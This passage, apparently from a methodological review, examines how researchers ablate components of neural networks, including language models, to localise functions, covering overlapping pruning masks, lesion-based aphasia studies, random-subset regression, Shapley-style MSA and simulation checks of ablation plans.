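Pruning shrinks a network by deleting the weights or units that seem least useful, often the smallest ones. A pruning mask lists what to delete. Suppose a researcher has 100 masks and, for each unit, compares the networks that lost it with those that kept it. If most of the masks that delete an irrelevant unit also delete a critical one, the irrelevant unit appears to matter, just as b did in the 100-patient example. This error is much easier to fix in networks than in patients, because the researcher can delete the irrelevant unit alone and see that nothing happens.

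Masks also overlap when researchers remove progressively more components from a ranked list. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to imitate Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. The study used a standard language model, OLMo, and a related one, OLMoE, in which each layer contains 64 small subnetworks called experts. For each word or part of a word, a router selects 8 of the 64.

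Wang and colleagues trained copies of each model on transcripts from people with one of the two disorders. They scored each component by multiplying each of its weights by the training signal that weight received, then adding up the absolute values. They then disabled the highest-scoring 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of components and gave the models a text version of a clinical aphasia test.

OLMoE has 1,024 experts, so these sets contain about 5, 10, 15 and 20 experts. The five with the highest scores are in every set, and the last five are only in the largest. If performance drops when the last five are disabled, they may be important on their own, or they may have been compensating for the experts already disabled. Disabling experts cumulatively can't show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues also disabled each expert separately, but they measured the effect on grammar, not on the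 aphasia test.

Removing the selected sets lowered the test score more than removing random sets of the same size, which also lowered it. This supports the claim that the selected components matter more than typical ones, but it is weaker evidence that they are specific to a type of aphasia. An expert receives a training signal only when the router uses it, so frequently used experts probably score highly whatever the text is about. Random experts would be used less often on average, and removing them would do less harm for that reason alone.

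The main results also came from replacing the components' weights with random values, which can add noise to the rest of the network as well as erase what the components had learned. The intact models scored only 93.97 to 94.82, and any score below 93.8 counts as aphasia, so a small general decline was enough for a model to be classed as aphasic.

In the standard model, the Broca and Wernicke sets lowered the score by similar amounts at the highest dose. In OLMoE, the Wernicke set lowered it more. This difference is suggestive, but an overall score can't show which disorder a model resembles. The evidence for that comes mainly from examples of the model's replies.

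Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) removed larger pieces in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They zeroed 25% to 100% of one weight matrix in one layer at a time, in five language models with about a billion weights each. The matrix was either one of four in the layer's attention part, which moves information between words, or one of three in its feed-forward part, which processes each word's position separately. Another language model checked 112,426 of the models' outputs for symptoms of aphasia.

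At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms differed more clearly. Feed-forward damage more often made the text vague, repetitive or off-topic, while attention damage caused relatively more problems with fluency and word forms.

A weight matrix is easy to remove because the software stores it as one object, but it isn't necessarily one functional unit. An attention matrix contains weights for all of a layer's attention heads, which are separate units that can respond to different features of the text. The results therefore apply to whole matrices and don't show where within a matrix any function is located.

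The matrices also differ in size. In Gemma, one of the models, a feed-forward "gate" matrix has about 27 times as many weights as an attention "key" matrix, which creates a problem like that of lesion size. Roll and colleagues addressed it by adjusting for the total number of symptoms and by comparing outputs of similar length. The difference between the symptom profiles of attention and feed-forward damage, 3.73 percentage points on their distance measure, fell only to 3.21 with the first method and 3.25 with the second. The two kinds of damage therefore probably differ in more than the amount of harm they do.

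The control with random weights is less reassuring, because the symptom count at the centre of the study did not distinguish targeted removal from random removal. Roll and colleagues ran this control only in Gemma, where they removed the same kind of matrix from 13 layers at once. Removing the key matrices made the average answer 89% shorter, while zeroing the same number of random weights hardly changed its length. Yet 80% of answers had a symptom after the targeted removal and 83% after the random one.

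The symptom labels are also uncertain. When a second language model rescored some outputs, its agreement with the first was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third model's agreement was 0.03. In free writing, the average rate of repetition and other symptoms in the same category was 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones, so most of this behaviour was present before the lesion. These results weaken any comparison with a human type of aphasia more than they weaken the claim that the two kinds of matrix contribute differently.

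### Components chosen for their activity

Researchers often select units by how strongly they respond to a task, using methods borrowed from brain imaging. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues used a test for the brain's language areas to find "language" units in language models. Ablating these units made the models worse at language tasks.

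*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that this could have happened without a language network. Zeroing units with extreme activity can push the rest of the model into states that did not occur in training, which harms performance regardless of what the units do. The paper raises the same concern about another search for a language network, which it says did not test whether the damage was limited to language.

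A unit's contribution to the next layer is its activity multiplied by its outgoing weights. Suppose two units have equal weights but activities of 5 and 0.01. Zeroing the first changes the next layer's input 500 times as much as zeroing the second. Selecting the most active units therefore tends to pick those whose removal disturbs the network most, even if they have nothing to do with the task.

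This makes the least active units a poor control. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used them as the control when it ablated units linked to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. It tested 20 models with eight ways of selecting units. The ablations generally impaired pragmatic reasoning too, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. The paper presents this as evidence that the two abilities share units. But if the control units are nearly silent, removing them should do little harm whether or not the abilities share units. The comparison therefore can't rule out that removing any equally active set would have the same effect. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* used random units as well as the least active ones, which is a fairer test.

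Three other studies compared selected units with random ones:

- *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons that seemed important for grammar, 1.1% of the total. The control disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer. The measure was how often the model's next word changed to a different part of speech.
- *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units most responsive to syntax, using 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each grammatical phenomenon. It then tested the damaged models on 500 other pairs.
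- *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) selected syntactic units separately in the attention parts, the feed-forward parts and the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

| Study | What the researchers did | Effect with selected units | Effect with random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* | Disabled neurons | 41.2% of words changed category | 3.6% |
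| *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* | Set units to an average value | Accuracy fell 7.88% | 5.82% |
| *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* | Ablated attention and feed-forward units | Accuracy fell about 3% | Under 1% |

The first study has the largest contrast, and its control rules out the possibility that the selected neurons were merely in more sensitive layers. The set as a whole clearly matters, but its link to grammar is less certain, because general damage would also change the model's choice of words. The experiment also can't show which of the 5,228 neurons were responsible.

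In the second study, ablating random units caused about three-quarters as much harm as ablating the selected ones, so only a small part of the drop can be attributed to the units' response to syntax. The researchers also tried setting the selected units to zero. The choice of replacement value hardly mattered in five kinds of model, whose average activity was close to zero. It mattered more in Gemma and most in GPT-2, an older model whose average activity is often far from zero.

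The third study shows even more clearly why a control is needed. Ablating the selected hidden-state units lowered accuracy by virtually the same amount as ablating random ones. Without that comparison, the drop would have looked like evidence that the selected units handle syntax. Every component in a layer reads from the hidden state and adds to it, so a single unit probably serves many functions. The software defines the boundaries between these units, but they don't seem to separate one function from another.

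### Attention heads removed in random sets

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, avoided most of these selection problems by removing random sets of attention heads. One of their six models, Llama 3.1 8B, has 1,024 heads. They ran this model 100 times on school mathematics problems, zeroing a different random set of heads each time and balancing the sets so that each head was zeroed in about the same number of runs. They then used lasso regression to estimate each head's effect.

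Removing the five heads with the largest estimated effects lowered the mathematics score by 40.6 points but the average score on four general tests by only 1.0 point.

Because the sets were random, they did not systematically pair a head that has no role in mathematics with one that has a role. Over 100 runs, though, a typical head's removals will by chance have a correlation of about 0.3 with those of at least one of the 1,023 others. Over 1,000 runs, this falls to about 0.1. The correlations that arteries produce in stroke data don't shrink this way as the sample grows.

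The individual heads on the list are therefore less certain than the effect of the whole set. When Bair and colleagues compared their top five with the five that did the most harm when removed one at a time, the lists shared a third of their heads on average after 100 runs and about half after 300. Two heads caused most of the damage. An earlier study of arithmetic had identified the same two by examining how they worked. It found that one tends to focus on the first number in a sum and the other on the second. This is stronger support than another ablation would be, because it doesn't depend on the same removals.

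The claim that mathematics is confined to a few specialised heads is harder to defend. Bair and colleagues excluded "universal" heads, which affect many tasks, from their search for specialised ones. That is reasonable, but mathematics still depends on universal heads. Removing just one of them lowered the average mathematics score by 81.3 points, the coding score by 63.4 and the general score by 37.9. The model also did badly when the researchers kept the specialised heads and removed most of the others. They describe the specialised heads as necessary but not sufficient.

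Some heads are not fully separate components, because heads in these models belong to groups that share some of their weights. Several of the selected heads were in the same group, and Bair and colleagues suggest that an ability may depend on the shared weights.

The function researchers assign to an attention head depends on which tests they use, as it did for the Donkey Kong transistors. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced performance to chance on a test of hazardous knowledge. Removing it had the same effect on a test of general academic knowledge with a very similar multiple-choice format, so the head probably helps with answering that kind of question. A researcher who used only the first test might have concluded that the head stored dangerous information.

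### What did the researchers never remove?

Bair and colleagues removed only attention heads, while Wang and colleagues removed only experts and feed-forward units. Neither study can show that the parts it left untested are irrelevant. Those parts are like brain regions that no stroke in a sample damaged, except that the researcher could test them with another run.

Testing every component individually still leaves most combinations untested. A network with 12 components has 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible sets to remove. Removing one component at a time tests 12 of these sets, or 0.3%, and leaves out all 66 pairs. If two components can each do the same job, removing either one has no effect, so both look unnecessary. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra, where the other players usually cover for one missing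 violinist, but the performance suffers if the whole string section leaves.

Language models seem to contain such backups. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removed features (recurring patterns of activity) associated with French. Removing several together affected French text more than their separate effects would suggest, but had no such extra effect on other languages.

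Bair and colleagues provide further evidence in a comparison of search methods. The first method removed each of the 1,024 heads singly and took the five that did the most harm. The second removed the most harmful head, tested all the others again in the damaged model, and repeated this until it had five. The third was their own method with random sets. The table shows how many points the model lost when they removed the five heads each method had found:

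| Ability | Single removals | Repeated search | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |

The repeated search did better for every ability, most clearly for swearing and rhyming. Some heads probably become important only after others are removed, although part of the improvement may reflect noise in the first ranking. The method with random sets needed only 100 or 200 runs instead of 5,120, but it assumes that the effects of removing heads roughly add up and treats any interaction as noise. It did well for swearing and poorly for rhyming, so that assumption seems to do more harm for some abilities than for others.

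Removing one part at a time may also miss more effects in larger models. When Roll and colleagues damaged one layer of a model with 7 billion weights, they detected no symptoms. When they zeroed a quarter of the weights in the gate matrices of several layers, 41% of answers contained repetitive loops, compared with 2% for the same damage to key matrices. The second experiment couldn't show which of those layers caused the loops. These results are a reason not to assume that maps of small models apply to larger ones.

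*Lost in translation* (2019), an opinion article, argues that large networks may have no critical components to find. It says that disabling nodes tends to degrade performance gradually, often in proportion to the number disabled, and that some networks can lose whole layers without performing worse. The results for attention heads count against this as a general rule. If the damage were proportional to the number of heads removed, removing 2 of 1,024 should hardly matter, yet removing the two most important heads lowered the mathematics score by 35%. The argument may still be right about networks trained with random units switched off, since such training encourages a network to spread its functions widely.

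Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, showed that single removals can mislead even in a tiny network. Their network had 19 neurons and 51 connections and played Space Invaders, scoring 337 points on average compared with 148 for random moves. They removed each neuron and each connection separately. Removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself harmed performance most. Yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

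Neuron 0 produces the action of doing nothing. An input from neuron −4 excites it, and the connection to itself holds it back. Without that self-connection, neuron 0 becomes too active and the player stands still. If the input is missing as well, there is nothing to hold back and the network plays normally. In simplified form, with 1 for normal play and 0 for failure:

| Input from neuron −4 | Self-connection | Performance |
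|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Intact | Removed | 0 |
| Removed | Intact | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |

Single removals make the self-connection look essential and the input look irrelevant. MSA instead averages a component's contribution over many combinations. If both connections are removed, restoring the input first lowers performance from 1 to 0, and restoring the self-connection then raises it back to 1. In the opposite order, neither step changes performance. Averaged over the two orders, the self-connection scores 0.5 and the input −0.5. The scores in the real network had the same signs, and MSA ranked neuron 0 as the most influential.

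Whether single removals give biased results, as Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude, depends on the question. A single removal correctly shows that the intact network can do without neuron 0. It doesn't show that neuron 0 has no role, because the neuron's effect depends on which other parts are working. MSA describes a component's average role across many damaged networks, so it may not answer a researcher's question about the intact one.

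The averages also take a lot of computation. The 51 connections alone have about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so even in this small network Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample about 70,000 sets of neurons or connections.

Their network also shows how a second analysis can seem to confirm a misleading ranking from single removals. They measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between neurons' activity. Removals that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the changes were unrelated to the MSA scores. The correlation changes and the score drops came from the same single removals, so neither could reveal an effect that appears only when two components are missing.

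## How should components be chosen for removal, and how can the choice be checked?

A researcher who can remove any combination of components still has to decide which combinations to test. An invented network with four components, c1 to c4, is small enough to compare several plans. Suppose that removing c1 lowers the network's score by 6 points and that removing any of the others does nothing. The researcher already has four runs left over from a pruning experiment:

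| Components removed | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| c1 and c2 | 6 |
| c1, c2 and c3 | 6 |
| c4 | 0 |
| None | 0 |

VLSM compares averages one component at a time. Here the average is 6 with c3 and 2 without it, a difference of 4. The differences for c1 to c4 are 6, 6, 4 and −4, and only the first is right. c2 gets the same difference as c1 because every run has either both or neither. c3 gets 4 because the only run without it also lacks c1. Removing c4 seems to help because the only run without it has c1.

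A regression on all four components correctly gives c3 and c4 weights of zero, but it can't divide the 6 points between c1 and c2 because any two weights that sum to 6 fit equally well. If the effects are additive, one more run with only c2 removed would show how many points each accounts for.

The four components have 16 possible subsets, including the empty one. If the researcher runs them all, each component is missing from eight runs, and each of the others is missing from four of those eight. With all runs weighted equally, the comparison of averages then gives 6, 0, 0 and 0.

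### Components that can replace each other

Now suppose the score drops by 6 only when c1 and c3 are both removed. Removing one component at a time then causes no drop. In the 16 runs, c3 is also missing from half of the runs without c1, so the average drop is 3 without c1 and 0 with it. The same comparison for c1, c2, c3 and c4 gives differences of 3, 0, 3 and 0.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks in which two or more components carry the same decision. Removing any one of them leaves the decision unchanged, but activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on a different input, changes it every time. Comparing the two results can therefore reveal a backup that single removals miss.

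The balanced averages find the right pair but not the rule that connects them. Several rules give the same averages:

| When the score drops | c1 removed | c3 removed | Both removed | Averages for c1 to c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each removal costs 3 points | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3, 0, 3, 0 |
| Only if both are gone | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3, 0, 3, 0 |
| If either is gone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3, 0, 3, 0 |
| If exactly one is gone | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

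The researcher can tell the first three cases apart by subtracting the two single drops from the joint drop. The result is 0 if the effects add up, 6 if either component can compensate for the other, and −6 if the network needs both. The last row shows that averages alone can mislead, because the balanced design gives every component a score of zero while single removals show two large effects. Single removals add only one run per component, so they are worth including wherever feasible.

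Testing every combination of components soon becomes impossible, but a carefully chosen fraction can give much of the same information. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four optional additions to an AI coding agent using 8 of the 16 possible combinations. They chose the 8 so that the effect of one addition wouldn't be confused with the joint effect of two.

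In the four-component example, the eight subsets with an even number of components removed have this property. They give 6, 0, 0 and 0 under the original rule and 3, 0, 3 and 0 when both c1 and c3 must be gone. But running only these eight of the 16 subsets can't distinguish a joint effect of c1 and c3 from one of c2 and c4.

### Random subsets and regression

With thousands of components, researchers can draw the subsets at random. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, remove a fixed share of the components in each run, record the network's output, and fit

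$$f(x) \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where *xᵢ* is 1 if component *i* is intact and 0 if it is missing. The weight *wᵢ* estimates how much the component contributes to the output. They fit a separate set of weights for each test example, but every example can use the same damaged networks.

They judged the weights by how well they predicted the results of new random removals:

| Model | Components | Removed per run | Runs | Correlation with new results |
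|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (small images) | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 (photographs) | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 (short stories) | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 (yes-or-no questions) | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

For ResNet-50, predictions based on removing one component at a time had a correlation of only 0.34. The number of runs required is less of an obstacle than it appears from the table, because using a fifth as many lowered the correlation for ResNet-18 only from 0.70 to 0.65.

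A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half the variance unexplained, and it measures how accurate the predictions are, not whether each weight is right. Shah and colleagues tested the weights more directly by planting a fault in a network. They trained it on images in which a small blue square often accompanied aeroplanes, so that adding the square to other images reduced its accuracy from 89% to 37%. Removing 25 components chosen using the weights raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one percentage point. The 25 components clearly matter as a set, but the test can't show that each one responds to the square.

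Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, applied the approach to ten models that answer questions about pictures. Removing heads one at a time had shown little. In one model, no attention head accounted for more than 5% of the change in output in 80% of cases. They therefore disabled a random 75% of the heads in each of 10,000 runs per picture. The fitted weights explained more than 77% of the variance on average in each model.

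Switching heads back on in order of weight recovered 80% of the output with fewer heads than an order based on single removals. Eliminating 80% of an intact model's output by removing the top heads took many more of them, probably because the model has backups for the top heads.

A sum of separate weights can't represent such backups. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a series of decision trees to the results of random removals, then extracts the combinations that matter most. A tree can split first on c1 and then, among the runs without c1, on c3. The first split relies on c1 having some effect on average, so the method would work when a failure requires removing both components, but it might fail under the last rule in the earlier table.

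Butler and colleagues tested the method mainly by hiding words or parts of images, using between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* runs for *n* parts. It predicted new results about 15 to 25% better than a lasso and needed about a tenth as many runs as an earlier method for finding combinations. For a model with 1,024 attention heads, that would be 20,480 to 81,920 runs, whereas testing every pair once would take 523,776. In a separate case study on Llama 3.1 8B, they could remove more heads with the method than with the lasso.

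### MSA with sampled orders

MSA, which averages a component's contribution over the orders in which components could be restored, can also use a random sample of those orders. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used 1,000 orders for the 256 experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Restoring the experts in one order produces 255 partly damaged versions of the model, so the analysis covered roughly 250,000 versions. It took just under nine days on one graphics processor, even with the model's weights stored at reduced precision.

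Dixit and colleagues computed the scores on simple arithmetic problems and checked them on a separate set of word problems. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one. Removing the top 40 lowered accuracy to zero. The ranking is therefore useful, but they didn't compare it with one based on single removals, so it's unclear whether nine days of computing produced a better ranking than 256 single-removal runs would have. They also accept that individual scores can't be used to tell whether two experts have the same function.

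Some methods choose runs more efficiently. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) skips the most heavily damaged versions, where adding one neuron makes little difference, and concentrates on neurons that might be among the most important. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) estimates the same kind of score by regression and, according to *RelShap* (2026), allocates its runs by subset size. This matters because most subsets of a large network are medium-sized. If each of 1,024 heads has an even chance of removal, about 95% of runs will remove between 480 and 544 heads, and almost none will test light damage.

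The 2024 method can also pair each run with a second one that removes everything the first left intact, so every component is missing from exactly half the runs. In tests on input features, the full method had half the average error of an older regression method. The drawback for ablation is that a run that removes only a few components is paired with one that removes almost all of them.

### Checks before the first run

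Researchers can find many faults in a list of planned removals before running the network. They can first count how often each component is removed, since a component that is never removed can't receive a meaningful score. They can then check the correlations between removals to see whether two components tend to be missing from the same runs.

Pairs aren't enough, as the stroke example showed when damage to b matched the combined damage to three other locations. The researcher should therefore also try to predict each component's removals from those of all the others. If *R*ⱼ² is the share of the variation that this regression explains, the variance of component *j*'s estimated weight is

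$$\text{Var}(\hat{w}_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,p_j(1-p_j)} \times \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, *pⱼ* is the share of runs without component *j*, and σ² is the variation in scores that the model doesn't explain. The last factor is the variance inflation. If *R*² is 0.9, the factor is 10, so the researcher needs ten times as many runs for the same precision. A correlation of 0.95 between the removals of two components is enough to cause this.

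These are the results for the four pruning runs:

| Component | Runs without it | Strongest co-removal correlation | *R*² | Variance inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| c2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| c3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| c4 | 1 | −0.58 | 0.33 | 1.5 |

The check finds the inseparable pair without using any scores. It also shows that the estimated effects of c3 and c4 each depend on a single run, which would be risky if the scores were noisy.

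Random removal keeps the inflation low only if there are enough runs. If *k* other components are removed independently across *n* runs, chance alone produces an average *R*² of about *k*/(*n* − 1). With 22,720 components and 100,000 runs, the average is 0.23, which gives an inflation of 1.3. With fewer runs than components, *R*² is 1 for every component, as it was for Bair and colleagues with 100 runs and 1,024 heads. They could still estimate effects with the lasso, under the assumption that only a few heads matter.

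Removing the same number of components in every run, as Shah and colleagues did, creates another dependence. The states of all the components but one determine the state of the last, so *R*² is 1 however many runs there are. Suppose each run removes two of the four components and only c1 matters. Drops of 6, 0, 0 and 0 with a baseline of 0 fit all six possible runs, but so do drops of 5, −1, −1 and −1 with a baseline of 2. The differences between components are the same, so the ranking is unaffected. To determine the overall level, the researcher can add a run with the intact network, which shows that the baseline is 0.

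### Rehearsing the analysis with invented causes

The ground-truth simulation that exposed the errors in stroke maps works for ablation plans too. The researcher makes each component in turn the sole cause, calculates the score that each planned run would produce, and applies the planned analysis. For the four pruning runs and the comparison of averages, the results are:

| Invented sole cause | Score of c1 | Score of c2 | Score of c3 | Score of c4 | Highest |
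|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | −4 | c1 and c2 tie |
| c2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | −4 | c1 and c2 tie |
| c3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | −2 | c3 |
| c4 | −3 | −3 | −2 | 6 | c4 |

With this plan, a researcher can identify c3 or c4 as the cause but can't tell c1 from c2. The researcher can either add a run that separates them or report them as one unit. The table also shows how large the false scores can be. Whenever c1 is the cause, the plan gives c3 a score of 4, which would look convincing to someone who didn't know this.

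A plan that passes this test could still fail in practice, because a single cause is the easiest case. The next step is to invent causes that involve two components. If the score drops only when c1 and c3 are both gone, the pruning runs produce the same four results as if c3 were the sole cause, and the analysis wrongly identifies c3 as the sole cause. Removing one component at a time would detect no drop here, even though that plan passes every single-cause test.

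For a large network, the rehearsal should include perhaps 10 or 20 causes of different sizes and realistic noise. The researcher can estimate the noise by testing the intact network on different sets of questions. If the planned analysis uses a lasso, the rehearsal should use the same penalty, or the same procedure for choosing it. Repeating the rehearsal with different numbers of runs shows how many the study needs. The rehearsal itself takes little computing because its scores are invented.

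The rehearsal can't show whether the researcher has divided the network into sensible components or whether real effects follow the invented rules, so a failure is more informative than a pass. If a plan misses a cause that the researcher planted, it will probably miss a real one in the same place.

### The price of random subsets

Testing random subsets usually takes many more runs than removing a few convenient components, and removing many components at once can break a network in ways that reveal little about how it normally works. In the earlier example, only c1 matters. If the network also fails completely, with a drop of 10, once any three components are gone, the averages across all 16 subsets become 6.75 for c1 and 2.25 for each of the others. The 2.25 comes entirely from runs in which the network failed completely.

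If the researcher keeps only the 11 subsets with at most two components removed, a regression again gives 6, 0, 0 and 0. Comparing averages would be slightly wrong, giving about −1.1 for c2 instead of 0, because when each run removes at most two components, runs that remove c2 are less likely to also remove c1.

Light removals can require more runs for the same precision. Under the variance formula, removing each component in 5% of runs instead of half takes about five times as many runs, if the unexplained variation stays the same. In practice that variation may shrink, since a lightly damaged network has fewer interactions to distort the regression.

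A pilot study can help find a reasonable percentage of components to remove. Shah and colleagues measured how much accuracy the network lost and whether its outputs still correlated with those of the intact network. Removing 15% of components greatly reduced accuracy in their ResNets but not in a vision transformer, so no single percentage suits every network. Kim and colleagues could disable 75% of heads, probably because they blocked only the information passing from the picture to the text and left the heads' other functions intact.

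Zero can also be an unnatural replacement value. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes using the component's average activity instead, as Kim and colleagues did, or its activity on a different input. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for interpretability methods, includes a version of ablation that learns which fixed value harms performance least. Shah and colleagues also tried halving a component's activity. The network's outputs then stayed close to normal even when many components were weakened at once. But a weakened component may still do its job, so halving its activity can hide the effect of losing it.

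Even a large random sample will miss rare combinations. If each run removes 5% of the components, three particular components are missing together in only about one run in 8,000. This matters for a claim that everything outside a chosen set is unimportant. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a strict standard to such claims: the output must stay the same whichever of the supposedly unimportant parts are missing. Removing them all at once tests only one combination. The paper's method therefore tests random combinations and also searches for the most harmful one, adjusting the strength of each part step by step to make the output worse. If the search finds a harmful combination, the researcher should repeat the test with a milder replacement value, since the damage could come from pushing the network into an unnatural state.
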